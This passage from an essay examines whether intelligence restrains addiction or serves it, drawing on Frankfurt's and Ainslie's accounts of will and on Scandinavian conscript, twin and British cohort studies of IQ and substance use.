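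A more practical reply is that even if Hume is right, reason can still change much of what people want, because they want most things as a means to something else. A man who takes sleeping pills every night because he wants to be rested may lose interest in them on learning that they are ruining his sleep. Hume's theory can also easily explain why the Scottish smokers with higher childhood IQs were more likely to quit once the dangers became clear. I think this is the best of the replies, but it is weakest when someone wants a thing for its own sake, which is where the service view is strongest. Information about consequences can then only show how pursuing that thing would interfere with other things the person wants. That may be enough for a drinker who loves his children. It could do nothing for someone who had stopped caring about anything else, though such people must be rare.

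### Ability without restraint

If intelligence serves whatever drive is strongest, it should make a difference mainly after a compulsion has begun. More intelligent people should be better at paying for the habit, fitting it around their work and arguing with anyone who tries to stop them. Halsted, who hid his morphine use for decades, fits this prediction. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's theory, although the thesis does not depend on it.

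The view also predicts that compulsions will be about as common among intelligent people as among everyone else, except where intelligent people know something others don't. Both this view and the restraint view can explain why childhood IQ began to matter for smoking when the dangers came to light. But once nearly everyone understood the dangers, the advantage of higher IQ should have shrunk if it came only from better information, whereas it should have lasted if it came from better control, as the restraint view holds.

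Medical records are a poor way to test the prediction about rates. If intelligent people are better at hiding an addiction, fewer of them will be diagnosed, and addiction will look rarer among them than it is. It would help to interview people who have never sought treatment and to use records of deaths from drink or drugs, which are harder to hide than addiction.

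## The case that it depends on the person's other aims

The competing-aims view explains the drinker who pours her whisky down the sink on Sunday more easily than the service view does. It holds that intelligence strengthens whichever aims a person backs, and a person can back an aim even while some other desire is stronger. Whether intelligence restrains a drive or assists it therefore depends on whether the person approves of that drive. A clever woman who hates her drinking will find better ways to stop, but if she saw nothing wrong with it, she would find better ways to carry on.

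### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains what it might mean to back a desire. The person must want that desire to be the one that makes him act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A second-order desire, meaning a desire to have a desire, is not enough by itself. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so as to understand them better, but has no wish to take it.

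Frankfurt then describes three men with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can to resist, but the craving always wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. The wanton has no preference about which of his desires wins and does whatever he most wants at the time. Frankfurt says a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order" and may think carefully about how to get the drug.

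Frankfurt was writing about free will and did not ask what would happen if his addicts were cleverer. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has been taking opioid tablets from the stock she looks after. Frankfurt's addicts have irresistible cravings, but she can sometimes resist or avoid hers. If she is of average intelligence, she behaves much the same whichever kind of addict she is. She takes tablets on most night shifts, and her records do not quite add up.

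Much higher intelligence would affect her behaviour differently in each case. If she is unwilling, she notices that she takes tablets only when she is alone with the keys. She gives up her night shifts, asks a colleague to count the stock, and sees a doctor about a medicine that blocks the effect of opioids. Her craving may be as strong as ever, but she faces it less often and gains less by giving in. If she is willing, she records a few tablets as broken each week, too few to attract attention, and keeps her doses low enough that nobody notices a change in her. If she is a wanton, her plans change with her moods. When an audit frightens her in the morning, she makes an excellent plan to stay off the drug, but by midnight she has found an equally good way round it. It is hard to say whether she would take more or fewer tablets over a year.

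The restraint view fits the unwilling pharmacist, and the service view fits the wanton. The willing pharmacist makes the effect of intelligence hard to measure. Pursuit counts as compulsive only if it seriously harms a person's other aims, and she may be clever enough to keep her job, health and marriage while still taking the drug. She would then no longer count as a case, and intelligence would seem to have prevented a compulsion when it had only reduced the harm from her drug use.

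### Evidence from ordinary temptations

Psychologists have tested a similar idea using working memory, which is closely related to general intelligence. *Explicit Attitudes, Working Memory Capacity, and Driving After Drinking* (Hatz, 2018) found that people with a high working memory capacity tended to act in line with their stated attitudes to drink-driving. Among people with a low capacity, there was no significant link between attitudes and behaviour. If this is right, a good working memory should help someone who disapproves of drink-driving to avoid it, but should do nothing to stop someone who thinks it is fine.

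Three studies in *Working memory capacity and self-regulatory behavior* found a similar pattern for sexual interest, tempting food and anger under provocation. In people with higher working memory capacity, automatic reactions had less influence on behaviour, and stated attitudes and goals had more. Broadway, Redick and Engle (2010) conclude that working memory helps people control themselves in pursuit of many different goals, though they acknowledge some negative findings. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* reports that intentions about diet and exercise also match behaviour much better in people with strong executive function.

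The evidence about alcohol and drugs is thinner. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity*, a review of research on why people fail to do what they intend, describes a study of people who meant to stop using illegal drugs. How far they succeeded depended partly on their tendency to think before acting, which is not the same as intelligence. *Self-control, implicit alcohol associations, and the (lack of) prediction of consumption* looked for the working-memory pattern in heavy-drinking students at a laboratory taste test, but the predictions largely failed. The competing-aims view therefore has some support for everyday temptations such as biscuits, but resisting those may have little in common with resisting a drug like heroin.

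### Ainslie's bargaining account

Frankfurt does not explain how a weaker desire could beat a stronger one. In *Willpower with and without effort*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2021) offers a mechanism based on hyperbolic discounting, which he was the first to demonstrate experimentally. He treats a person as a succession of competing interests, in which long-term interests give way to short-term ones as a temptation gets close. He calls the result bargaining because a person deciding what to do now also considers what her choice will lead her to expect of herself later.

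Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 60 to a woman and a clear head the next day is worth 100. Her discount rate, k, is 1 per day, which is very steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. When the drink is in front of her, she values the clear head at 100 / (1 + 1), or 50, so she drinks.

Now suppose she chooses for seven evenings at once. Today she values tomorrow's drink at 60 / 2, or 30, and the clear head she would have after refusing it at 100 / 3, or about 33. She also values the clear head more than the drink for every later evening. Over the week, the drinks add up to about 156 and the clear heads to about 172, so she stays sober. Ainslie calls this resolve. The woman treats tonight's choice as a test case for a whole series of choices, and she uses a personal rule such as "no drinking on weekdays" to define the series.

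She could also drink tonight and stay sober for the other six evenings, which is worth about 182, compared with 172 for keeping her rule. If she really believes she will drink "just this once", this option is always more attractive. She holds back because she suspects that if she drinks tonight she will drink tomorrow as well. Let p be the chance that a lapse tonight leads her to drink all week, and assume that otherwise she would keep to the rule. Drinking tonight is then worth about 182 - 26p, so she will keep her rule only if she thinks p is above roughly 0.38.

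Intelligence could raise or lower her estimate of p. She might raise it because she remembers how her last three exceptions ended, or lower it by arguing that tonight is different because she has just lost a big case. Ainslie's example of a workable exception is a cigarette on one's birthday. Birthdays are rare and nobody can choose when to have one, but a lawyer can find a hard day in almost any week, and the more inventive she is, the more respectable exceptions she will find.

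On this account, people need skill at bargaining with themselves, which even brilliant people can lack. A review of Ainslie's earlier book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Cheever, whose more serious problem, in Ainslie's view, is that he bargains badly. Ainslie also argues that seeing further ahead does not by itself make a person's choices consistent, which counts against the simplest form of the restraint view.

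The evidence for this is suggestive. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, though they have strong urges at other times, as if a rule with no exceptions leaves nothing to argue about. In a 1970s experiment that Ainslie cites, people's craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. That fits his claim that a lapse does harm by changing what people expect of themselves. But people have become only modestly more patient when experimenters asked them to choose between whole series of small rewards. In a study of 200 adults doing boring tasks, participants showed little awareness that how they did on one occasion was evidence of how they would do on the next. Ainslie fairly replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, but his main mechanism still lacks a strong direct test.

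### When rules become compulsive

A personal rule can also work too well. If one lapse puts every later choice at risk, even a harmless exception feels dangerous. Ainslie compares people with a long history of such commitments to old bureaucracies that have grown rigid with precedent. A woman who started counting calories to stop herself bingeing may find that she cannot eat a slice of her son's birthday cake, though the slice would do her no harm and her refusal upsets him. She adopted the rule for her health and now gives up other things she wants in order to keep it. If the harm becomes serious, keeping the rule is itself a compulsive pursuit. Her intelligence may not help much, because someone who is good at spotting excuses can mistake a sensible reason for an excuse.

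Repeated failure causes a different kind of rigidity. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class, loses her nerve and concludes that she "can't talk in class". She stops trying, partly to protect her confidence in other situations. A smoker who has failed to quit six times may likewise decide that cigarettes are the one thing she cannot control. She still wishes she did not smoke, but she now applies her intelligence to aims she thinks she can achieve.

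### Whether the drive produces the approval

The competing-aims view may be wrong to treat a person's approval as separate from the drive. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that a desire can influence a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. A gambler may sincerely approve of gambling at midnight and be appalled by it the next morning. Watson also objects that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are only more desires, and that a person might not care which of those wins. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and held that a person can commit himself so decisively that no further question arises, but Watson finds that arbitrary. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt himself raised a similar question about these higher-order attitudes in later articles.

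Watson would look instead at what people value, meaning the principles and ends they would defend as part of a good life when calm and not deceiving themselves. This works for the gambler, who is calm every morning. It is less helpful when a drive never lets up, or when the pursuit itself may affect the person's judgement, as starvation may in anorexia.

If a drive produces its own approval, the competing-aims view could still predict behavior correctly, since a clever person would still work for a drive she approved of. But its explanation would be doubtful, because approval would be one more effect of having a strong drive, and the service view already says that intelligence works for strong drives. If patients stop approving of a pursuit after a treatment weakens the drive behind it, that is some evidence that the drive was producing the approval.

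### Predictions that could fail

The view also risks explaining every result after the fact. Its defenders could say that an intelligent addict who quits must have opposed her drug use, and that one who continues must have approved of it. To avoid this, researchers have to ask people what they approve of before anyone knows the outcome, and defenders have to say in advance what would count against the view.

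If the effect of intelligence depends on a person's other aims, intelligence should protect people from addiction, because most people have jobs, families and health that an addiction would damage. It should not protect them from pursuits they endorse, and more intelligent people might even engage in those pursuits more often or for longer.

It is harder to say what the view predicts for unwanted rituals, but weak protection is a more reasonable prediction than strong protection. Someone who hates her checking has every reason to use her intelligence against it. But checking brings relief within seconds, and an intelligent person can always think of another reason to doubt that the stove is off. Because this prediction depends on extra assumptions about how rituals work, a finding of weak protection would support the view less than the other two results would.

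| | Restraint view | Service view | Competing-aims view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Rarer among more intelligent people | About as common, unless they know of a danger that others do not | Rarer, because addiction damages other aims |
| Unwanted rituals | Rarer or milder if intelligence improves control; no difference if it only improves foresight | About as common | Slightly rarer or milder |
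| Endorsed pursuits | Rarer, and people give them up sooner | About as common, but people pursue them more skilfully | No rarer, and perhaps more common or longer lasting |
| People who already have an addiction | More intelligent people quit sooner | More intelligent people are better at paying for it and hiding it | More intelligent people quit sooner if they want to quit, and hide it better if they do not |

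Rates of addiction can't distinguish the restraint view from the competing-aims view, since both predict that addiction will be rarer among more intelligent people. A better test would be to take people who are already addicted and have childhood IQ scores on record, ask them whether they want to stop, and follow them for several years. If the higher scorers quit more often whether or not they had wanted to stop, that would support the restraint view. If they quit more often only among those who wanted to stop, that would support the competing-aims view. If higher scorers were no more likely to quit in either group, that would support the service view. Researchers would have to ask more than once, and at different times of day, because a drinker who wants to stop in the morning may no longer want to by evening.

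## Whether more intelligent people become addicted less often

Men who do well on intelligence tests at 18 are much less likely than other men to be diagnosed with addiction later. The pattern holds for both alcohol and illegal drugs in records covering well over a million Scandinavian men. It is less clear how much of the difference intelligence itself causes.

Nearly everyone knows that alcohol and heroin can ruin a life, so better information is unlikely to explain much of the difference in addiction rates. The difference therefore counts against the service view, unless poverty or incomplete records explain it.

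### The Swedish conscripts

Capusan and colleagues used the tests that the Swedish army gave to about 90 per cent of young men born between 1950 and 1962. They left out anyone who already had an addiction diagnosis, then searched the medical and death records of the rest for alcohol use disorder. They report an average follow-up of 60.5 years, but this is counted from birth. The men took the tests at about 18, so the records cover roughly 42 years after testing.

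| IQ group | Men | Share of all men | Later alcohol use disorder | Rate | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 119,217 | 21% | 11,876 | 10.0% | 32% |
| Middle | 303,778 | 53% | 19,434 | 6.4% | 52% |
| High | 150,860 | 26% | 6,023 | 4.0% | 16% |

If the high scorers had developed the disorder at the middle group's rate, there would have been about 9,650 cases among them instead of 6,023. If all 573,855 men had developed it at the high scorers' rate, there would still have been about 22,900 cases, compared with the 37,333 that occurred. So even if intelligence caused the whole difference, raising everyone to the high scorers' level would have prevented only about two in five cases.

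The army reported scores on a nine-step scale, with each step worth about 7.5 IQ points. The high group covered the top three steps, so it started at an IQ of about 111, and most of the men in it were bright but not exceptionally so.

Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to have a parent with an addiction (11.6 per cent against 7.2) and to have had depression or anxiety themselves (13.0 per cent against 6.9). They were also two and a half times as likely to have grown up in a crowded home. Before adjustment, the low group's rate of alcohol use disorder was 64 per cent higher than the middle group's. After Capusan and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), it was 43 per cent higher (a hazard ratio of 1.43). The high group's rate was 40 per cent lower than the middle group's (0.60). Leaving out the first five years after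 the test hardly changed the result for low scorers, so men who were already drinking heavily at 18 do not explain the low group's higher rate.

A larger Swedish study is more informative about the top of the range. Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, in *Cognitive ability and risk for substance misuse in men*, followed 1,361,066 men born between 1958 and 1991 and recorded each man's first conviction, medical treatment or death related to alcohol or drugs. Each year there were 131 such events per 10,000 men on the lowest step of the cognitive ability scale, 48 on the middle step and 15 on the highest. The rate fell by 17 to 29 per cent with each step up, and the declines were no smaller near the top.

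Capusan and colleagues instead describe a risk that changes steeply among low scorers and only gently among high ones. The disagreement may be partly about the scale used to measure risk. In Latvala's figures, the rate drops by 30 events per 10,000 men a year between the lowest step and the next, but by only 6 between the second-highest step and the highest, because the rate is already low by then. Even on the highest step, which held the top 4 per cent of men, 1,525 of 56,636 had an event, with follow-up averaging about 17 years across the cohort. Not all of them were addicted, since a single drink-driving conviction counted as an event.

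### Drugs, gambling and gaming

Intelligence seems to make more difference to drug addiction than to alcohol addiction. Earlier research, including a study of Swedish hospital admissions by Gale and colleagues, had often found that low scores predicted the two about equally well. In the larger sample, Latvala and colleagues found that each step of 7.5 IQ points down the scale raised the rate of medical treatment or death by 32 per cent for alcohol and 46 per cent for drugs. These figures look smaller than those in some other papers because they cover only one step. Over 15 points, the rate is multiplied by 1.32 × 1.32 = 1.74 for alcohol and 1.46 × 1.46 = 2.13 for drugs.

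Norwegian doctors' records show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025) studied 272,351 men born in the 1970s, about 96 per cent of the Norwegian-born men who could have taken the army's test. They used the diagnoses family doctors made when the men were aged 36 to 40. A man who scored 15 points higher than another had a little over half the odds of being diagnosed with chronic alcohol abuse, about half the odds for drug abuse, and slightly less than half for abuse of medicines. The very highest scorers showed no sign of greater risk.

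However, higher scorers had fewer psychiatric diagnoses of almost every kind. The link with psychosis was as strong as the link with alcohol abuse, and attempted suicide was linked as strongly as drug abuse. Anxiety and depression had weaker links, and only bipolar disorder had almost none. This makes the restraint view's explanation less convincing, because foresight might keep a man away from heroin, but it is hard to see how it would keep him from becoming psychotic. Nordmo and colleagues suggest several explanations that don't involve restraint. Men with low scores may suffer more stress from failure at school and work, live in worse neighbourhoods, and get less suitable treatment when they fall ill.

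The evidence on gambling is thinner. In the Dunedin study, people with higher childhood intelligence were less likely to have a gambling problem. Of the 975 people with enough data, 180 had a problem at some point before age 45. Slutske and colleagues found that most of these problems were brief, with 129 of the 180 people reporting one at only one of the study's six assessments. The other 51 are closer to compulsive pursuit because their problems came back or continued. They had poorer childhoods than the 129, but Slutske and colleagues report no difference in intelligence or self-control between the two groups. With only 51 people in one group, they could easily have missed a difference.

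Some of the protection against gambling may come from financial knowledge. Childhood IQ correlated at 0.60 with practical financial knowledge at 45, and Slutske and colleagues think that people who lack this knowledge may be more likely to get into trouble with gambling. If so, the service view can explain part of the gambling result as an effect of better information.

Research on video games has relied on small groups of patients. In *Association of General Cognitive Functions with Gaming Use in Young Adults* (2021), Jang, Chung and colleagues gave a full IQ test to 64 people with internet gaming disorder at a Seoul hospital, 33 with milder problems and 63 healthy volunteers. The patients with the disorder had lower IQs than the volunteers, including the 14 who played regularly. The patients did worse on verbal questions and speed, but not on visual puzzles.

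This is weak evidence that more intelligent people become addicted less often. People who played for more hours had lower IQs, but people with more severe addiction symptoms scored lower only on the speed tests. Jang and colleagues tested everyone once, so the long hours of gaming might have come before the low scores. They also did not measure depression, which can slow people down on timed tests. They report that earlier comparisons of gamers' IQs had given inconsistent results.

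### Whom the records miss

Only about one in six people with alcohol use disorder receives treatment, according to National Elf Service's *Alcohol use disorder and IQ*, a commentary on the Swedish conscript study. Most people with an alcohol problem therefore never appear in a medical register, and many of them could be hiding it, as the service view predicts.

A rough calculation shows how much better the high group would have to hide addiction for hiding alone to produce the Swedish result. Suppose doctors diagnose one in six addicted men in the middle group. If they diagnosed only about one in ten in the high group, the true addiction rates in the two groups would be equal. A difference of that size is quite possible. The difference would have to be larger to account for the whole gap between the low and high groups. If doctors diagnosed one in six addicted men in the low group, they would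 have to diagnose only one in fifteen in the high group.

Hospital records and questionnaires both fall well short of a full count of people with alcohol problems. In the Danish conscript study, Grønkjær and colleagues found hospital diagnoses for 207 men, while 256 men said they had been treated for an alcohol problem. About 152 men were in both groups, so about 104 reported treatment but had no hospital diagnosis, and about 55 had a diagnosis but did not report treatment.

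Conviction records, which don't depend on anyone seeking help, suggest that hiding is only part of the explanation. A driver who fails a police breath test goes to court whether or not he has told a doctor about his drinking. After adjusting for childhood social class, Latvala and colleagues found that each step down the intelligence scale was associated with a 29 per cent higher rate of convictions for drink-driving and drug offences, nearly as large as the 33 per cent increase for medical events. More intelligent men may also be better at avoiding the police, however.

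Capusan and colleagues also used interviews that asked 5,424 Americans about all eleven signs of alcohol use disorder. They had no IQ scores for these people, so they gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants linked to performance on mental tests. The tenth of people with the highest scores had 35 per cent lower odds of the disorder than the tenth with the lowest. Interviews can identify people who have never seen a doctor about their drinking, although people can lie to an interviewer too.

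*Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences* cites British cohort research in which more intelligent children grew up to drink more often and to have more drinking problems. This seems to conflict with the Scandinavian results, but the difference may be one of severity. The conscript study relied on specialist care and deaths, so its cases were probably severe. Latvala and colleagues likewise found that low scores predicted medical treatment and death better than they predicted convictions, and think that intelligence matters most for the more serious kinds of misuse. Intelligent people may drink more and get into as much minor trouble over it, but end up in hospital less often. That would fit all of these results, but so would the possibility that intelligent people who are addicted are better at staying out of hospital.

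The conscript studies include no women. *School achievement, IQ, and risk of alcohol use disorder* (Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2017) covers both sexes, using school results at 16 for nearly 1.8 million Swedes. Results one standard deviation higher were associated with a 53 per cent lower rate of alcohol use disorder in men and a 48 per cent lower rate in women. School results are weaker evidence than IQ scores because they depend on more than intelligence. In the Dunedin study, childhood intelligence had about the same link with gambling problems in both sexes. All of this research comes from rich countries, and most of it from countries with generous public health care.

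### Brothers and twins

If intelligence itself protects people from addiction, a man should be less likely to become addicted than a brother who scored lower. Capusan and colleagues found that low-scoring men had a 37 per cent higher rate of alcohol use disorder than their middle-scoring brothers, with a margin of error from 22 to 55 per cent. This is close to the 43 per cent difference among men in general, so growing up in the same family explains little of the link between scores and alcohol use disorder that remained after the earlier adjustments.

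The high scorers' advantage over their middle-scoring brothers was not statistically significant. This could mean that high intelligence protects no more than average intelligence, or that there were too few pairs of high- and middle-scoring brothers to detect a difference. Latvala and colleagues also compared brothers and found a clear difference, but their method assumes that each step on the scale has the same effect, so it cannot show whether the protection between brothers continues above the average. The evidence that low intelligence raises the risk is therefore better than the evidence that high intelligence lowers it.

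The studies report their results in different units, so the table shows them all on one scale, as a man's rate of diagnosis (or, for Nordmo and colleagues, his odds) relative to that of a man who scored 15 points higher. A figure of 1 would mean no difference.

| Study and outcome | Men in general | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Latvala and colleagues, alcohol | 1.74 | 1.51 (brothers) |
| Latvala and colleagues, drugs | 2.13 | 1.85 (brothers) |
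| Kendler and colleagues, alcohol | 1.85 | 1.39 (identical twins, predicted) |
| Nordmo and colleagues, alcohol | 1.73 | 1.18 (brothers, allowing for schooling) |
| Nordmo and colleagues, drugs | 1.98 | 1.56 (brothers, allowing for schooling) |

The difference between Norwegian brothers is small and only just statistically significant for alcohol, but much clearer for drug abuse. The figures for brothers are probably somewhat too low, because errors in testing matter more when the real differences are small. Two brothers may differ by only a few points, and a bad night's sleep before the test could hide that difference. The Norwegian test had a reliability of 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the variation in scores was noise.

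Genes could still explain the differences that remain between brothers, so identical twins would be a better test. Kendler and colleagues fitted a model to data on pairs of cousins, brothers and identical twins whose scores differed. The model predicts that a twin who scored 15 points lower than his identical brother would have a 39 per cent higher rate of alcohol use disorder. They conclude that family influences explain part of the link and low ability causes the rest.

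Latvala and colleagues put much more weight on shared genes. Using twins, half-brothers and brothers raised apart, they estimated a genetic correlation of between -0.39 and -0.52 between intelligence and substance misuse. This does not by itself contradict Kendler and colleagues, because if intelligence protects people from addiction, genes that raise intelligence will also lower the risk of addiction, which produces a genetic correlation.

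The findings conflict mainly over influences that affect one brother and not the other, such as an illness or an inspiring teacher. If intelligence protects people, whatever raised one twin's score should also have lowered his risk of misuse, and Kendler's model implies that it did. Latvala and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind among twins. In their other two comparisons, individual influences that raised a man's score tended to raise his risk slightly, although the genetic link outweighed them.

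Neither result is conclusive. Kendler's figure for twins is a model's prediction, and Latvala and colleagues had only 1,819 pairs of identical twins and 449 pairs of brothers raised apart. In their genetic analysis, they also counted only misuse within ten years of the army test, when most of the men were under 30. Danish men with a psychiatric diagnosis related to alcohol received their first one at 45 on average, so the analysis must have missed many future alcoholics. Latvala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a causal effect.

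### Testing for cause with gene variants

Mendelian randomisation is another way to test for a causal effect. In pooled data from the United States, Britain and Australia, with 113,325 cases of alcohol use disorder, Capusan and colleagues found that gene variants linked to lower scores on mental tests raised the risk of the disorder. The same was true in Finnish data with 20,597 cases. But the variants had no significant effect on how much people drank. This suggests that intelligence affects whether people develop a drinking disorder more than how much they drink.

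The effect in the pooled data may be small. If the estimate of 0.11 is in log odds, as such estimates usually are, 15 fewer IQ points raise the odds of the disorder by about 12 per cent. Among Scandinavian men in general, the difference was more than 70 per cent. The genetic studies combined many mental tests, some of them crude, which may have weakened the result. Still, much of the difference between men with high and low scores could have some other cause.

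Capusan and colleagues then asked whether intelligence affects addiction through education, and got conflicting answers. In the pooled data, variants linked to intelligence had no remaining effect (-0.02) once the researchers accounted for variants linked to schooling, which had a clear effect (0.20). In the Finnish data, however, intelligence had a large effect of its own (0.56) and schooling had almost none (0.04).

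They attribute this to differences between the countries. Where access to good schools and health care is unequal, as in the United States, people with low scores get less education and suffer for it. In Finland, schooling may partly make up for a low score. This is plausible and fits the findings on Swedish conscripts, for whom schooling accounted for only 14 per cent of the effect of IQ.

But the conflict might also come from the method. Intelligence and schooling share much of their genetic influence (their genetic correlation is about 0.65), so their effects are hard to separate, and small differences in the data can change the result. When Capusan and colleagues controlled only for the part of schooling that does not reflect intelligence, the effect of intelligence disappeared in Finland as well. They also estimated that 55 per cent of the effect in the pooled data works through education,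 but the margin of error runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Depression complicates the comparison further, because controlling for it removed the effect of intelligence in the pooled data but left a clear effect in Finland.

### Poverty and schooling

A poor childhood does not explain much of the link between lower intelligence and addiction, at least in Scandinavia. When Nordmo and colleagues adjusted for parents' income and education, the link with alcohol and drug abuse barely changed. Latvala and colleagues got the same result when they adjusted for the father's occupation. The men's own education explained more of the link. Among Norwegian men with the same amount of education, those with IQs 15 points lower had about 1.5 times the odds of a drug abuse diagnosis, compared with twice the odds among men in general.

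That adjustment may overcorrect, because addiction can also cut schooling short. A boy who starts taking drugs at 16 may leave school because of them, and his short education would then be a result of the drug use it seems to explain. *Disentangling the Correlates of Drug Use in a Clinic and Community Sample* (Heyman, Dunn and Mignone, 2014) found that among American drug users, drug use, IQ, impulsiveness, psychiatric symptoms and years of school were all strongly correlated with one another.

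Swedish children start school in the year they reach a certain age, so those born in December are the youngest in the class and tend to do slightly worse. *Nature of the causal relationship between academic achievement and the risk for alcohol use disorder* (2020) used this pattern to test whether lower achievement raises the risk of alcohol use disorder among 930,182 Swedes. In the ordinary comparison, people whose results at 16 were one standard deviation lower had 2.14 times the rate of the disorder. The ratio was 1.52 when the study used only the differences in results that came from month of birth, and 1.43 after further adjustment. A separate model based on relatives estimated a ratio of 1.44 for identical twins.

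A child's birthday has little to do with how intelligent he will be as an adult, so the result suggests that doing well at school gives people some protection from alcohol, whatever their ability. But the youngest children in a class have older friends, who may introduce them to drink sooner, and that would raise their risk even if their school results had no effect.

If much of intelligence's effect on addiction comes through schooling, it matters why schooling protects people. A degree can bring a good job and a settled home, which a drinker would be afraid to lose. That would support the competing-aims view. But education may also protect people by keeping them out of debt, dangerous work and neighbourhoods where drugs are easy to buy. Intelligence would then reduce addiction by making the drive less likely to take hold, rather than by restraining it.

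One of the Norwegian results goes against the idea that intelligent men are safer mainly because they have more to lose. Ability made more difference among men with only compulsory schooling than among men with degrees, even though men with little schooling usually have worse jobs and less money, and so have less to lose. Nordmo and colleagues tested this for all mental disorders together, so it might not hold for addiction. They also compared percentages, which can differ more in a group where diagnoses are common. Among men with low scores and only compulsory schooling, 37.8 per cent had received some psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.5 per cent of high scorers with a master's degree.

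## Trying, quitting and carrying on

The Scandinavian records cover men whose drinking or drug use had already led to a doctor, a court or an early death, so they cannot show whether more intelligent men were less likely to try a drug, less likely to become addicted after trying it, or quicker to stop. Studies that follow people from childhood suggest that more intelligent people are more likely to try drugs, at least in Britain, but also more likely to give up smoking.

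### Trying drugs and alcohol

The 1970 British Cohort Study follows people born in Britain in a single week of April 1970. Nearly 8,000 of them took mental tests as children and answered questions about illegal drugs at 30. Women who had scored in the top third at age five had more than twice the odds of having used cannabis or cocaine in the past year as women who had scored in the bottom third. Among men, high scorers had about one and a half times the odds of having used amphetamines, ecstasy or more than three different drugs. The results were similar for scores at age ten. Differences in social class, education and income did not explain the link between scores and drug use.

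Batty, Deary and colleagues (2008), in *Childhood mental ability and adult alcohol intake and alcohol problems*, found that members of this cohort with higher IQ scores at ten drank more, and more often, at 30. For each extra 15 points of childhood IQ, the odds of having a drinking problem were also 38 per cent higher in women and 17 per cent higher in men. Hatch, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Childhood cognitive ability and adult mental health*, found a link in the same direction among 1,875 people born in 1946 and assessed at 53.

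The results on problem drinking seem to count against the restraint view, but they may partly reflect how researchers identify a problem. Hatch and colleagues used CAGE, a short questionnaire that asks whether people have ever felt they should cut down, been annoyed by criticism of their drinking, felt guilty about it, or had a drink first thing in the morning. Two yeses usually count as a sign of a problem. A thoughtful woman who drinks two glasses of wine a night might say yes to the questions about cutting down and guilt, while a man who drinks far more but never worries might say no to all four. If more intelligent people worry about their drinking sooner, the questionnaire will overstate how many of them have a problem.

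More intelligent people also seem to drink less dangerously. UT Southwestern's *UTSW study explores link between high school IQ and alcohol use* (2024) describes research on 8,254 people who were in their last year of high school in Wisconsin in 1957. For each extra IQ point at school, people were 1.6 per cent more likely to drink moderately or heavily in later life, or about 27 per cent for 15 points. "Heavy" drinking began at 30 drinks a month for women and 60 for men, or about one and two a day. But people with higher IQs were less likely to binge, meaning to have five or more drinks in one session. *Correlates of Adult Binge Drinking* reports that more intelligent children in a British cohort also grew up to drink more often but binge less.

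Genetic research separates cannabis use from cannabis use disorder more sharply. Davis, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Education shares distinct genetic influences with substance use and disorder*, examined the genetic influences on how long people stay in education, and looked separately at the part that reflects cognitive ability. They estimated that 71 per cent of the variants this part shares with cannabis use push both traits in the same direction, compared with 38 per cent for cannabis use disorder. An even balance would be 50 per cent. So the variants that help people do well on mental tests tend to make them more likely to try cannabis but less likely to become addicted to it.

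The contrast is weaker for alcohol, where the figures were 48 per cent for the amount people drink and 38 per cent for alcohol use disorder. The cannabis result also has an exception. Of the 54 individual variants most clearly shared with cannabis use disorder, 44 raised or lowered both traits together. Davis and colleagues conclude that many variants with small effects protect people, while a few with strong effects raise their risk. Some of the contrast between cannabis use and disorder may also arise because the data came from different sources, with research volunteers reporting whether they had ever used cannabis and doctors diagnosing the disorder.

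### Curiosity, money and company

Davis and colleagues suggest that openness and curiosity both help people do well at school and make them want to try drugs. This would fit the 1970 cohort, where the link with illegal drugs remained after researchers allowed for education and income. But neither the cohort research nor the genetic research tested whether curiosity was the reason.

Money and social life probably matter more for alcohol. The Wisconsin researchers found that income explained part of the link between IQ and drinking, perhaps because well-paid people have more stressful jobs or more social occasions to drink. *How Competent are Adolescent Bullying Perpetrators and Victims* found that more intelligent young people in the Netherlands used more alcohol and cannabis, and suggests that student life might be the reason. But income and education may not fully explain the link. *Intelligence,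 alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences* cites a study of American twins in which cognitive ability predicted drinking independently of family background and genes.

A more ambitious theory is that intelligent people are drawn to whatever is new in evolutionary terms, including alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Kanazawa and Hellberg tested this in *Intelligence and substance use* (2010) on large samples from Britain and the United States, and found only partial support. More intelligent children in both countries grew up to drink more, but they used more tobacco only in the United States and more illegal drugs only in Britain. Tobacco is equally new to both peoples in evolutionary terms, so local customs seem a better explanation.

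The restraint view does not predict that intelligent people will avoid alcohol and drugs altogether, so none of this counts much against it. This may even mean that the Scandinavian figures understate how well intelligent people avoid addiction after they have tried something. Suppose 30 of every 100 high scorers try a drug and 1 becomes addicted, while 20 of every 100 low scorers try it and 2 become addicted. Low scorers are then twice as likely to become addicted overall, but three times as likely among those who tried the drug (1 in 10 against 1 in 30).

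Such a gap could come from money and social support rather than restraint. Davis and colleagues point out that both can protect people from the harm drug use does. A student who misses a month of lectures may have parents who pay for a therapist and a college that lets her retake the year, while a warehouse worker who misses a month of shifts will probably lose his job.

### Quitting smoking

Smoking is a good test of whether information and intelligence together can restrain a drive. Many people already smoked when the warnings came, so researchers can study who acted on them. They can also check whether higher IQ was still an advantage once nearly everyone had heard the warnings, as the restraint view predicts.

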